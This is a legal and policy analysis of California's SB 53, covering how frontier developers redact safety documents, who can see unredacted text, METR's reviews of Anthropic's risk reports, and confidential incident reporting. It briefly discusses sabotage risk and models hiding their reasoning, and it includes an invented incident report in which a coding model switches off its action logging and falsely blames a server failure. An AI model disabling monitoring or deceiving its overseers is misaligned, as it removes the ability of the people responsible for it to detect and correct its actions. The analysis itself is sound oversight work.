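The later starting date fits the statute better. The duties arise when a developer "redacts information in a document", and a new version is a new document in which the developer has again chosen to redact. The instruction to construe the act liberally also supports the later date. The arguments for the earlier date are that the information does not change from one version to the next and that a single period is easier to administer than one that restarts every year. No court appears to have settled the point, so the later date is the safer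 choice for a developer.

A transparency report is tied to one model release, so the two dates will often be the same. But developers do reissue these documents. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, where it had rated alignment risk "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in a later section. If that card had contained a redaction, the safe course would have been to keep the full text until at least 25 June 2031, five years after the correction.

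### What to keep

Section 22757.12(f)(2) requires a developer to keep "the unredacted information", not the unredacted document. A developer could arguably comply by saving only the removed words, which would be nearly useless without the text around them. The section also does not expressly require a developer to keep the evidence behind the redacted information. For example, a company that redacts a test score has to keep the score, but may not have to keep the records of the test.

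A prudent developer would keep:

- a complete unredacted copy of every version it published, along with the redacted copy exactly as it appeared online;
- a list that connects each redaction to the removed words, the ground and the note;
- the reasoning at the time, the name of the person who approved it, and supporting evidence, such as access records showing that the company really did protect a claimed trade secret;
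- the test results or other records needed to show that the removed statements were true;
- the dates when each version went online and came down, with a digital fingerprint of each file so that the company can later show that nobody has changed it.

This archive needs strong protection because it gathers the details that the company considered too dangerous or valuable to publish. It also has to survive changes of staff and software, and perhaps the sale of the company. SB 53 does not require developers to deposit a copy with the state.

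### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain one set of safety documents for legal compliance and another under the company's own policy. The duty to write a note covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with section 22757.12.

OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework under the California act. The company announced it on 28 May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework has no marked redactions and no redaction note.

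Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Its best-documented redactions are in the long risk reports it publishes under the voluntary policy. These redactions show how one company explains redactions in practice, but they are not evidence about its compliance framework. The two sets of documents are not completely separate, however, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February says it "may serve some regulatory requirements". If Anthropic relied on such a report to meet section 22757.12, the duty to write a note would apply to that report.

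The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a promise close to the statutory duty. The company will disclose the existence of each redaction in a public risk report and aim to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". The policy's list of possible reasons is broader than the one in SB 53, because it includes contractual obligations and "other confidential business information", and the company does not present it as complete. A redaction that the policy allows could therefore be improper in a document that the act requires.

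Anthropic has used two styles of note. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it explained all the redactions in one statement near the beginning. It said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Its April report on Claude Mythos Preview has nearly the same statement. The February report seems to have had at least five redactions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that for a previous review, apparently of the February report, it had five passages that are missing from the public version.

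The February Risk Report, a separate document, uses footnotes instead. One of them explains the removal of an entire appendix.

| Document | Written for SB 53? | Marked redactions | Stated ground | Form of the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | No | Apparently at least five | Risk of misuse, or commercial sensitivity | One statement for the whole report |
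| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | No | At least two | Public safety | A one-line footnote for each |
| Anthropic, report on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Some; the statement gives no number | Risk of misuse, or commercial sensitivity | One statement for the whole report |

The two footnotes in the February Risk Report are almost identical, but readers can learn more about what was removed from one than from the other. Anthropic replaced the appendix, including its title, with the words "Appendix redacted" and a footnote citing public safety. Readers learn why the appendix was removed but not what it was about. In a document covered by SB 53, this would probably fail the duty to describe the redaction's character, unless naming the subject would be dangerous. The other footnote follows an item in a list of security controls. The item explains that a second employee must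 approve access to model weights, so readers can infer roughly what kind of detail is missing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a voluntary report from October, gives a better explanation. The company left out the names of the affected organizations and some detail about each case, both to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems and because they had asked it to. This tells the reader what kind of information was removed and why. Under SB 53, the first reason could count as protecting public safety, but the organizations' request would not be enough by itself.

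Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review part of the August report and published the review, which criticized a redaction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had redacted one entire incident that the review rated among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. The review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. A model's opinion of its developer's report deserves some caution, but the suggestion is sensible. A short abstract of a removed incident would also largely describe the redaction's character.

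OpenAI's framework has no redactions, most likely because the text is too general to need any. The company lists protections for unreleased model weights, such as encryption, continuous monitoring and multi-party approval, but gives no settings, locations or dates. Anthropic's February Risk Report describes ten security controls, some of them quite specifically. For example, certain privileged accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted part of that list and still told readers more about its security than OpenAI did, so a lack of redactions doesn't necessarily make a document more open.

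Another explanation is that the most sensitive findings belong in other documents, including the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state. A company could also remove text before publication without marking it. Nothing in OpenAI's framework suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out from the text alone. Two companies are too few to establish what is normal, and practice at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft may differ.

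### How redactions go wrong

Unmarked deletions are the hardest failure to detect. A reader can look for missing section numbers, references to parts that do not exist, totals that do not add up, and sentences that disappear between versions. In the February Risk Report, the subsections skip from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9, and there is a reference to Appendix 7.12 although the appendices end at 7.9. These discrepancies are reason to ask Anthropic about them, but they do not prove that it hid anything, because ordinary editing often leaves such slips and Anthropic marked other redactions in the same report.

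These doubts affect how people read even a frank document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic's August report for revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, but only on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

A developer can reduce this doubt by stating when it has removed nothing, though SB 53 does not require this. METR researchers included such a statement in their October 2026 review of one section of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, reported that it had redacted nothing, and described the minor changes they had made after hearing from the company. A similar statement in a framework would give readers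 an explicit claim to hold the company to, rather than just an absence of redaction marks.

Boilerplate is easier to spot because the same words recur across documents. Anthropic (2025) used an early form of its general statement in a pilot risk report before SB 53 took effect, and the statements of February and April 2026 follow it closely. They give two reasons joined by "or", so a reader cannot tell which reason applies to which redaction. In 2025 and February 2026, the first reason covered text that would "directly" increase the risk of misuse. The April statement omits that word, which on its face allows more redactions.

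The second reason in these statements improves on SB 53 by weighing commercial harm against the public benefit of disclosure. But "commercially sensitive" information is a much wider category than trade secrets, so a developer that copied the statement into its SB 53 framework would cite a ground for redaction that the act does not contain.

Some redactions fail because the hidden text is still in the file. If an editor draws a black box over a sentence in a PDF, the words may remain underneath, where anyone can copy them. Lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, made this mistake in a 2019 court filing, and reporters read the hidden passages within hours. Removed words can also survive in bookmarks, comments, image descriptions and earlier revisions. If the missing item is a short name or a number, the width of the gap can also help readers work out what it was.

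A developer should delete the redacted text before it creates the public file, put a mark of standard length in its place, and then try to recover the text by searching and copying. Leaving the text recoverable is a mistake that is very hard to reverse, because a company cannot take back a trade secret or a dangerous instruction that strangers have already saved.

Finally, a redaction note can contradict something else the company has published. A developer might claim that a test's name is a trade secret when its own researchers have used the name in a paper, or write that it removed no results when its system card cites a result from the missing passage. Outsiders can find such conflicts using only public documents. Fortune (2026) reported that in early 2026 a watchdog group compared OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's own framework and accused it of violating SB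 53. OpenAI replied that it was in compliance and that a statement in the report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. The dispute was about safeguards rather than a redaction, but outsiders can check a redaction note in the same way if it is specific enough to contradict.

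## Who can see the unredacted text

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts documents it publishes on its website must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the law does not routinely require it to show them to anyone. OES receives confidential reports on other matters, but it does not receive the redacted text.

Outsiders can still see the full text in four ways. The Attorney General can demand it in an investigation, the parties to a lawsuit can obtain it through discovery, an employee can report it, and the developer can invite an evaluator to read it.

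### Investigations by the Attorney General

The Attorney General can demand documents from a developer without suing it first. Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, and the Attorney General heads the Department of Justice. Investigators can subpoena documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. If the developer refuses, they can ask a court to order it to comply.

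The legal standard for this kind of subpoena is low. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), which arose from an antitrust investigation, the California Supreme Court upheld its use where the agency had authority to make the inquiry, the demand was reasonably definite, and the documents were reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. On that reasoning, the Attorney General could ask every large frontier developer for its unredacted text once a year, without suspecting any of them of a violation. No court appears to have considered such a program under SB 53.

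A subpoena can also cover evidence of whether a redaction was justified. The redacted text alone may not show whether a claimed trade secret was really secret, but access records and internal emails might.

The public would not learn much directly, because Section 11183 makes it a misdemeanor for an officer to divulge confidential business information obtained this way, with exceptions for purposes such as testifying in court. The larger obstacle is that the Attorney General's staff have many other laws to enforce, and a plausible-looking redaction note gives them little reason to open an investigation.

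### Discovery in a lawsuit

Once someone files a civil action, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If the Attorney General sued over a redaction, the full text would be relevant.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but plaintiffs in other lawsuits could also obtain the unredacted text. The family of someone killed in an AI-related accident might want the company's unredacted account of its safeguards. So might an investor who claims that the company misled the market, or an employee who claims that it retaliated against them for making a safety complaint. Each would have to show that the text is relevant to their own claim.

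The company can object that the text is a trade secret. Section 1060 of the Evidence Code lets the company refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court held that a company that proves it has a trade secret can withhold it until the other side shows that the information is necessary to prove or defend against a material part of the case. Even then, the judge can allow only lawyers and expert witnesses to see it.

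A lawsuit is the most likely way for redacted text to become public against the developer's wishes. California's court rules presume that documents filed for a trial or a major motion are open to the public, and a judge may seal them only to protect an overriding interest. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon should easily meet that standard, but a disappointing test score should not.

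### Disclosures by employees

The Attorney General and private plaintiffs have to guess what a redaction hides. A covered employee may already know.

SB 53 prohibits developers from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from giving the Attorney General information that they reasonably believe reveals a violation of the act. An improper redaction could be such a violation. An employee who sees the company hide a failed safety test by calling it a trade secret can therefore report both the redaction and the test result, even after signing a confidentiality agreement. Federal trade-secret law also gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

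SB 53's protection for employees who disclose information is narrow. It may not cover an engineer or a communications officer who knows the redacted text but has no responsibility for critical safety incidents. The definition of a covered employee probably also excludes most independent contractors. An employee who sends the redacted text to a journalist cannot rely on this part of the act, because it protects disclosures only to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. If an employee reports to the Attorney General, the Attorney General may keep the report confidential.

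### Evaluators whom the developer invites

A developer can show outside experts its unredacted text under a confidentiality agreement without giving up its trade secrets. It chooses the experts, decides what they see and negotiates what they may publish. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and to summarize how much they took part in assessing a model, but the developer may truthfully report that they took no part.

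According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, legislators added to the bill a duty to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before final passage.

Anthropic has made the most detailed public case for giving independent evaluators access. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Evaluators still need an invitation from within the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, had the power to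 request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but thezvi noted that the Trust had not done so when the report came out.

### What METR found behind Anthropic's redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of an outsider comparing redacted text with the original. Anthropic wrote these reports under its voluntary policy, so METR was not judging whether the redactions complied with SB 53. It used four tests instead:

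- what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much;
- whether the company's stated reasons were sound;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any removed text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The third test goes beyond SB 53, which requires no such balancing.

The first review concerned a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions, along with a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR described the redactions as small and said they covered how the company filtered training data, how it trained its models, how successive models differed, and the status of its internal research.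 METR found the redactions justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been removed.

METR's feedback also improved the public text. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of redacted information about how much computing power had gone into its newer model. That information was among the little redacted material that affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

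The second review covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR counted five redactions, each with its own footnote in addition to the general statement near the beginning. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators went through the labels:

| Anthropic's label | Redactions | METR's view | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property protection | 4 | Three fit the label. The fourth contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. | The three could qualify if they met the definition of a trade secret. The fourth would probably need another ground. |
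| Public safety | 1 | "Public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate. | The developer could cite public safety, cybersecurity or both, but should name the grounds it relies on. |

The last column applies the act's wording to METR's descriptions and is not METR's own judgment. METR broadly supported the redactions. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. Still, at least one of the five labels was wrong or incomplete in a way that no outside reader could have detected.

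Some of the most useful information was missing even from the unredacted report. Anthropic privately told METR that one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. It also disclosed that an automated scan for dangerous incentives in the model's training had failed on 4% of the training environments. METR published both facts in its review, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of private information in the report. Its favorable judgment therefore covers only the redactions.

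The February 2026 Risk Report shows the same problem more clearly. METR reviewed its section on whether AI could automate research and development, which had no redactions that Anthropic wanted checked. The section relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one respondent never directly answered the question about the threshold. METR considered Anthropic's sentence inaccurate and expected the company to correct it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. A reviewer who checked only the redactions would have missed the error, because the sentence was unredacted and the reason to doubt it was in the company's records.

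The public and private texts differed again in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

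The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not simply false, but it didn't show readers how close that estimate was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How independent METR was

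Anthropic controlled METR's access and had some control over what it published. The terms changed from one review to the next.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, internal review, written answers, interview with one employee | Review before publication under a confidentiality agreement | None |
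| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| Automated research, February Risk Report, May 2026 | Supplementary internal document and written answers | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Misalignment, August Risk Report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Redaction and a veto | No redactions; minor changes after comments |
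| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The veto is the most serious weakness in these arrangements. Anthropic does not seem to have used it, but an evaluator that knows its client can block a review may soften it. Readers also cannot know how many reviews a company has vetoed unless somebody reveals them. METR said in the spring that it wanted future clients to have only a right to redact.

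METR initially had limited access to Anthropic's employees. In 2025, to check for misrepresentation, it planned structured interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers to its questions. It had completed only one interview when it published. It found no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power.

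By the autumn of 2026, METR had much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

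This deeper access came with much heavier redaction. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, though it warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

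That table serves roughly the same purpose in an evaluator's report as a redaction note should serve in a developer's. Even so, the public must trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's reason is credible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But the developer may want to remove more of an evaluator's report as the evaluator learns more, so giving evaluators better access does not automatically make the public better informed.

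### Access under other laws

Legislators elsewhere have tried two stronger approaches, giving officials the full text and requiring an outside review. The table compares SB 53 with five other sets of rules.

| Law | Status | Main check beyond the redacted text | What starts the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | The Attorney General's general investigative powers | The Attorney General's decision |
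| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Attorney General reads the full safety protocol and audit report; an auditor reads unredacted materials | A request by the Attorney General; a compulsory yearly audit |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Enacted | Third-party review | The developer's choice |
| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted in 2026 | Third-party review | A legal duty on the developer |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model | A request by the Commission |
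| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The AI Office receives the full framework and model reports | Automatic for companies that sign the safety chapter |

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have let the Attorney General read a developer's full safety protocol on request, a power California gave up in SB 53. The bill would have exempted that copy from the Public Records Act and required the developer to keep the full text for as long as the model was available, plus five years. It would have allowed redactions where "reasonably necessary", which is arguably a looser standard than SB 53's "necessary".

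The bill also required the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. A rule like that makes access to the full text much more useful, because an official learns little more from the unredacted version of a vague document.

New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have given the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division the full protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. An early draft had required third-party evaluations, but after what CSIS calls fierce opposition, the signed text required developers only to disclose whether they used them, whereas Illinois kept the requirement for third-party evaluations.

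The European rules give officials the most access. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and it must protect any trade secrets it receives. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, requires more. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They also submit a report on each covered model, redacted only where national security law requires it, while the public gets at most a summary of either document.

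Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so EU regulators can expect to read these California companies' safety documents in full. California officials would have to subpoena the redacted parts of the documents the companies publish under SB 53. The EU and California documents may differ, but the arrangement undercuts any argument that showing a regulator the full text is unworkable.

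### Does SB 53 verify anything?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. It said enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so might reach only fairly egregious cases. ARI also pointed out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

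*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Newsom convened after his veto, had supported the group's position. It warned that transparency alone is insufficient and, as ARI quotes it, called independent verification "necessary to validate industry claims".

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues offer the main defense in their Carnegie report. They argue that acting too early can entrench bad rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by producing evidence that can inform later laws. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state starts by trusting them and then checks their claims. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the 2025 state report. He has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at OES, though both worked on the Carnegie report before taking those jobs.

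On redactions, ARI has the better argument about how the act works today. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee complaints give the state information that the public lacks, but none of them provides a regular check on whether a developer had good reason to remove a passage. ARI's criticism goes too far only if it implies that the state is powerless, because the Attorney General could begin checking redactions under existing law. A few well-chosen subpoenas each year might make developers more careful.

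The two sides also partly agree. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step and objects mainly to copying it at the federal level. The Carnegie paper doesn't treat the law as complete either, and calls for California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI systems.

### California's new laws on verifiers and auditors

In 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills that could help create such organizations. He describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster.

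A California Assembly committee analyzed a bill on the same subject that the nonprofit Fathom sponsored, and explained how the two roles could fit together. A state commission would write minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced standards for safety. Ordinary auditors would check whether developers met the minimum standards. The best-qualified auditors could become independent verification organizations and judge whether a developer had gone well beyond the minimum. These details describe a proposal and may differ from the enacted laws.

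For redactions, the main benefit would be a supply of reviewers whose independence does not depend entirely on terms they negotiate with the developer. A registered auditor could compare the redacted framework with the full text and report whether each redaction met one of SB 53's five grounds. But the Governor's descriptions of the two laws include no requirement that frontier developers hire a reviewer or open their archives. Until the Legislature imposes one, a developer can probably still refuse to have its redactions checked.

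### The November 2026 proposals

The state's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would remove that choice by requiring developers to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Most of the proposals would need new legislation to become binding.

A law that made review compulsory would still need to specify who can see redacted text. Otherwise, it could require a reviewer to test a model without letting the reviewer read the passages redacted from the developer's framework, or let the reviewer read them without asking it to judge whether the redactions were proper. METR's experience suggests that the law should give the reviewer the full text and the evidence behind it, because the survey error and the failed scans came to light through material outside the reports. It also suggests that the developer should be able to remove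 real secrets from the published review but not veto the review, and that the state should receive the reviewer's complete findings, so that at least one public body can read the evidence even if the developer removes most of it from the public version.

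## Filing confidential reports with the Office of Emergency Services

Under SB 53, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), and large ones also send it summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally. Covered employees can also report concerns confidentially, but to the Attorney General. The public cannot read any of these reports, so their value depends on what they contain and which officials see them.

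### Reporting a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, but only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so. In brief, the four kinds of incident are a breach of model weights that results in death or injury, a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model, outside a test, that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), these categories did not cover OpenAI's 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

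A developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, but the act does not define discovery. The date is usually clear when someone is injured. In a deception case, engineers might notice strange behavior and take weeks to decide whether it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The instruction to construe the act liberally favors counting from the day the developer knew the facts that made the incident reportable. The developer could argue that it discovers the incident only when it concludes that the risk is materially higher, but this reading would reward a slow investigation.

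Business groups objected during the bill's passage that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The act addresses this by letting a developer file an amended report when it learns more. But the act uses the word "may", so a developer that later finds an incident was much worse than it first reported has no clear duty to tell OES.

If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has a shorter limit of 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed this duty in July 2025, after comparing the bill with a New York bill that required reports within 72 hours. The committee gave the example of a model that had helped someone develop a biological weapon, and reasoned that law enforcement could respond faster than the office receiving the ordinary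 reports.

The committee also explained that a developer must still file the ordinary report after alerting the authorities. The law's text is a little less clear, because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, but a careful developer would do both. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 3 March and learns at 9 a.m. on 6 March that lives are in imminent danger. It should alert the authorities by 9 a.m. on 7 March and report to OES by 18 March.

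The report to OES has four required fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The table shows two ways to fill them in for an invented incident in which a company's coding model, during ordinary work, switched off the software that recorded its actions and told engineers that a server had failed.

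| Field | Thin answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "3 March" | "27 February, when the model first switched off the recording, to 3 March, when an engineer noticed" |
| Reasons it qualifies | "The model deceived staff outside an evaluation." | "The model's false explanation stopped staff from monitoring it. It could reach the servers that hold model weights, so we think catastrophic risk was materially higher." |
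| Short and plain statement | "A model interfered with monitoring. We have fixed the problem." | The model's name, what it did in the unrecorded period as far as the company knows, what remains unknown, and what the company has changed |
| Internal use | "Yes" | "Yes, in our software engineering" |

The brief answer in the second field is defective because it does not explain why catastrophic risk was higher. The brief statement in the third field is harder to challenge because the act does not separately require the model's name, the number of people harmed, the cause or the remedy. A developer can therefore argue that an account without them is enough.

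The committee's two analyses, from July and September 2025, call this field a "detailed description" of the event, but the statute says "short and plain". A court would follow the statute, though it could treat the analyses as evidence that legislators expected more than a sentence or two. Federal courts also use "short and plain" for the statement that opens a lawsuit, which must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. A similar test would suit these reports, since OES needs enough facts to judge whether the incident is what the developer claims.

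OES must review the reports it receives from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The act also encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold. The definition behind the reporting duty covers only frontier models, but a developer could use the act's separate definition for employee reports as a guide, because it covers foundation models in general.

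### Summarizing the risks of internal use

By default, a large frontier developer sends OES a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months. It can choose another "reasonable" schedule without approval if it tells OES in writing. The act does not define "reasonable." A company that assesses its models every four months could sensibly file at the same interval. A company that replaces its best model several times a year would struggle to defend a yearly schedule, since the state might not hear about a model until the company had stopped using it.

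Even the default schedule allows a delay, because starting to use a new model does not trigger a filing. If a company files on 31 March and starts using a much more capable model on 1 April, it may not have to send OES anything about that model until the end of June.

The developer must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the act does not directly require it to make one. That duty comes from the developer's own framework, which must describe its approach to assessing this risk and which the developer must follow. A vague framework could therefore lead to few assessments and little to summarize. If a developer made no assessment in a given quarter, the text does not clearly require it to say so. Sending a one-line notice anyway would be sensible, so that OES could distinguish a quarter without assessments from a missed filing.

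OES must limit access to these summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know" and protect them from unauthorized access. The rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", not only the summaries, so it arguably also protects an incident report that marks the incident as associated with internal use. The act has no equivalent access rule for other incident reports.

### The state's portal and guidance

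Within Cal OES, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center receives both filings. Its web page links to one secure portal, repeats the three-month rule and refers readers to the full act. The page has no guidance on how long a summary should be, what it should cover or when the 15 days begin, so developers have to work from the statute.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* web page directs developers to the same center. Until 1 June 2026, the department also took non-confidential comments on the act's definitions through an online form. It told commenters to leave out confidential and proprietary information and warned that it might share their responses publicly under their names.

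Some professional summaries of the act are wrong about these filings:

- CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from a legal publisher, tells developers to report incidents to the Attorney General, as the July 2025 version of the bill required. A company that followed this advice would send its report to the wrong agency.
- Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) leaves out the deception category and applies the 15-day limit only to large developers.
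- The law firm ZwillGen writes that large developers must report their internal-use assessments, when the act asks only for summaries.

### What a developer can leave out

A developer may redact when it "publishes documents to comply with this section", which means section 22757.12. This right does not cover incident reports, because developers do not publish them and because the duty to file them is in section 22757.13. Section 22757.12 does cover internal-use summaries, but it requires developers to "transmit" them, not publish them. The penalty clause covers documents that a developer must "publish or transmit", which suggests that the Legislature gave the two words different meanings.

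A developer therefore has no clear right to send OES a summary with passages blacked out. It will rarely need to black anything out, because it writes the summary itself and can leave out sensitive details. The act does not define "summary" or list what one must contain, so a developer could probably omit its test methods, individual scores and disagreements among its staff, as long as it fairly conveyed what it had assessed and concluded.

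An omission of this kind is harder to detect than a redaction in a public document because the developer does not have to mark or explain it. The act does not require the developer to keep the assessment being summarized, and it gives OES no express power to demand that assessment or question the developer about it. The state could therefore know less about what a confidential summary omits than readers know about a well-explained redaction in a published framework.

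The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers confidential reports as well as public statements. But if a summary described the reassuring tests and left out an alarming one, OES would have trouble discovering the violation without help from an employee or an investigation by the Attorney General.

Federal obligations can also justify leaving information out. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, or to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company that tested a model for a federal agency under a contract forbidding disclosure could omit those results, but it would still have to summarize its other assessments.

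### How internal-use assessments became confidential

The July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to publish their internal-use assessments. Amendments dated 5 September replaced this requirement with one for confidential summaries. They also completed a wider reduction in what developers had to report, shown in the table. The middle column includes changes that the bill's author agreed to at the July hearing.

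| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use assessments | Published in full on the developer's website, with redactions allowed | Summaries sent to OES |
| Timing of those assessments | A schedule in days, set out in a public document | Every three months, or a schedule that the developer gives OES |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To OES |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only if death or injury results |
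| Deception by a model | Reportable without proof of higher risk | Reportable only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| First crossing of a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |

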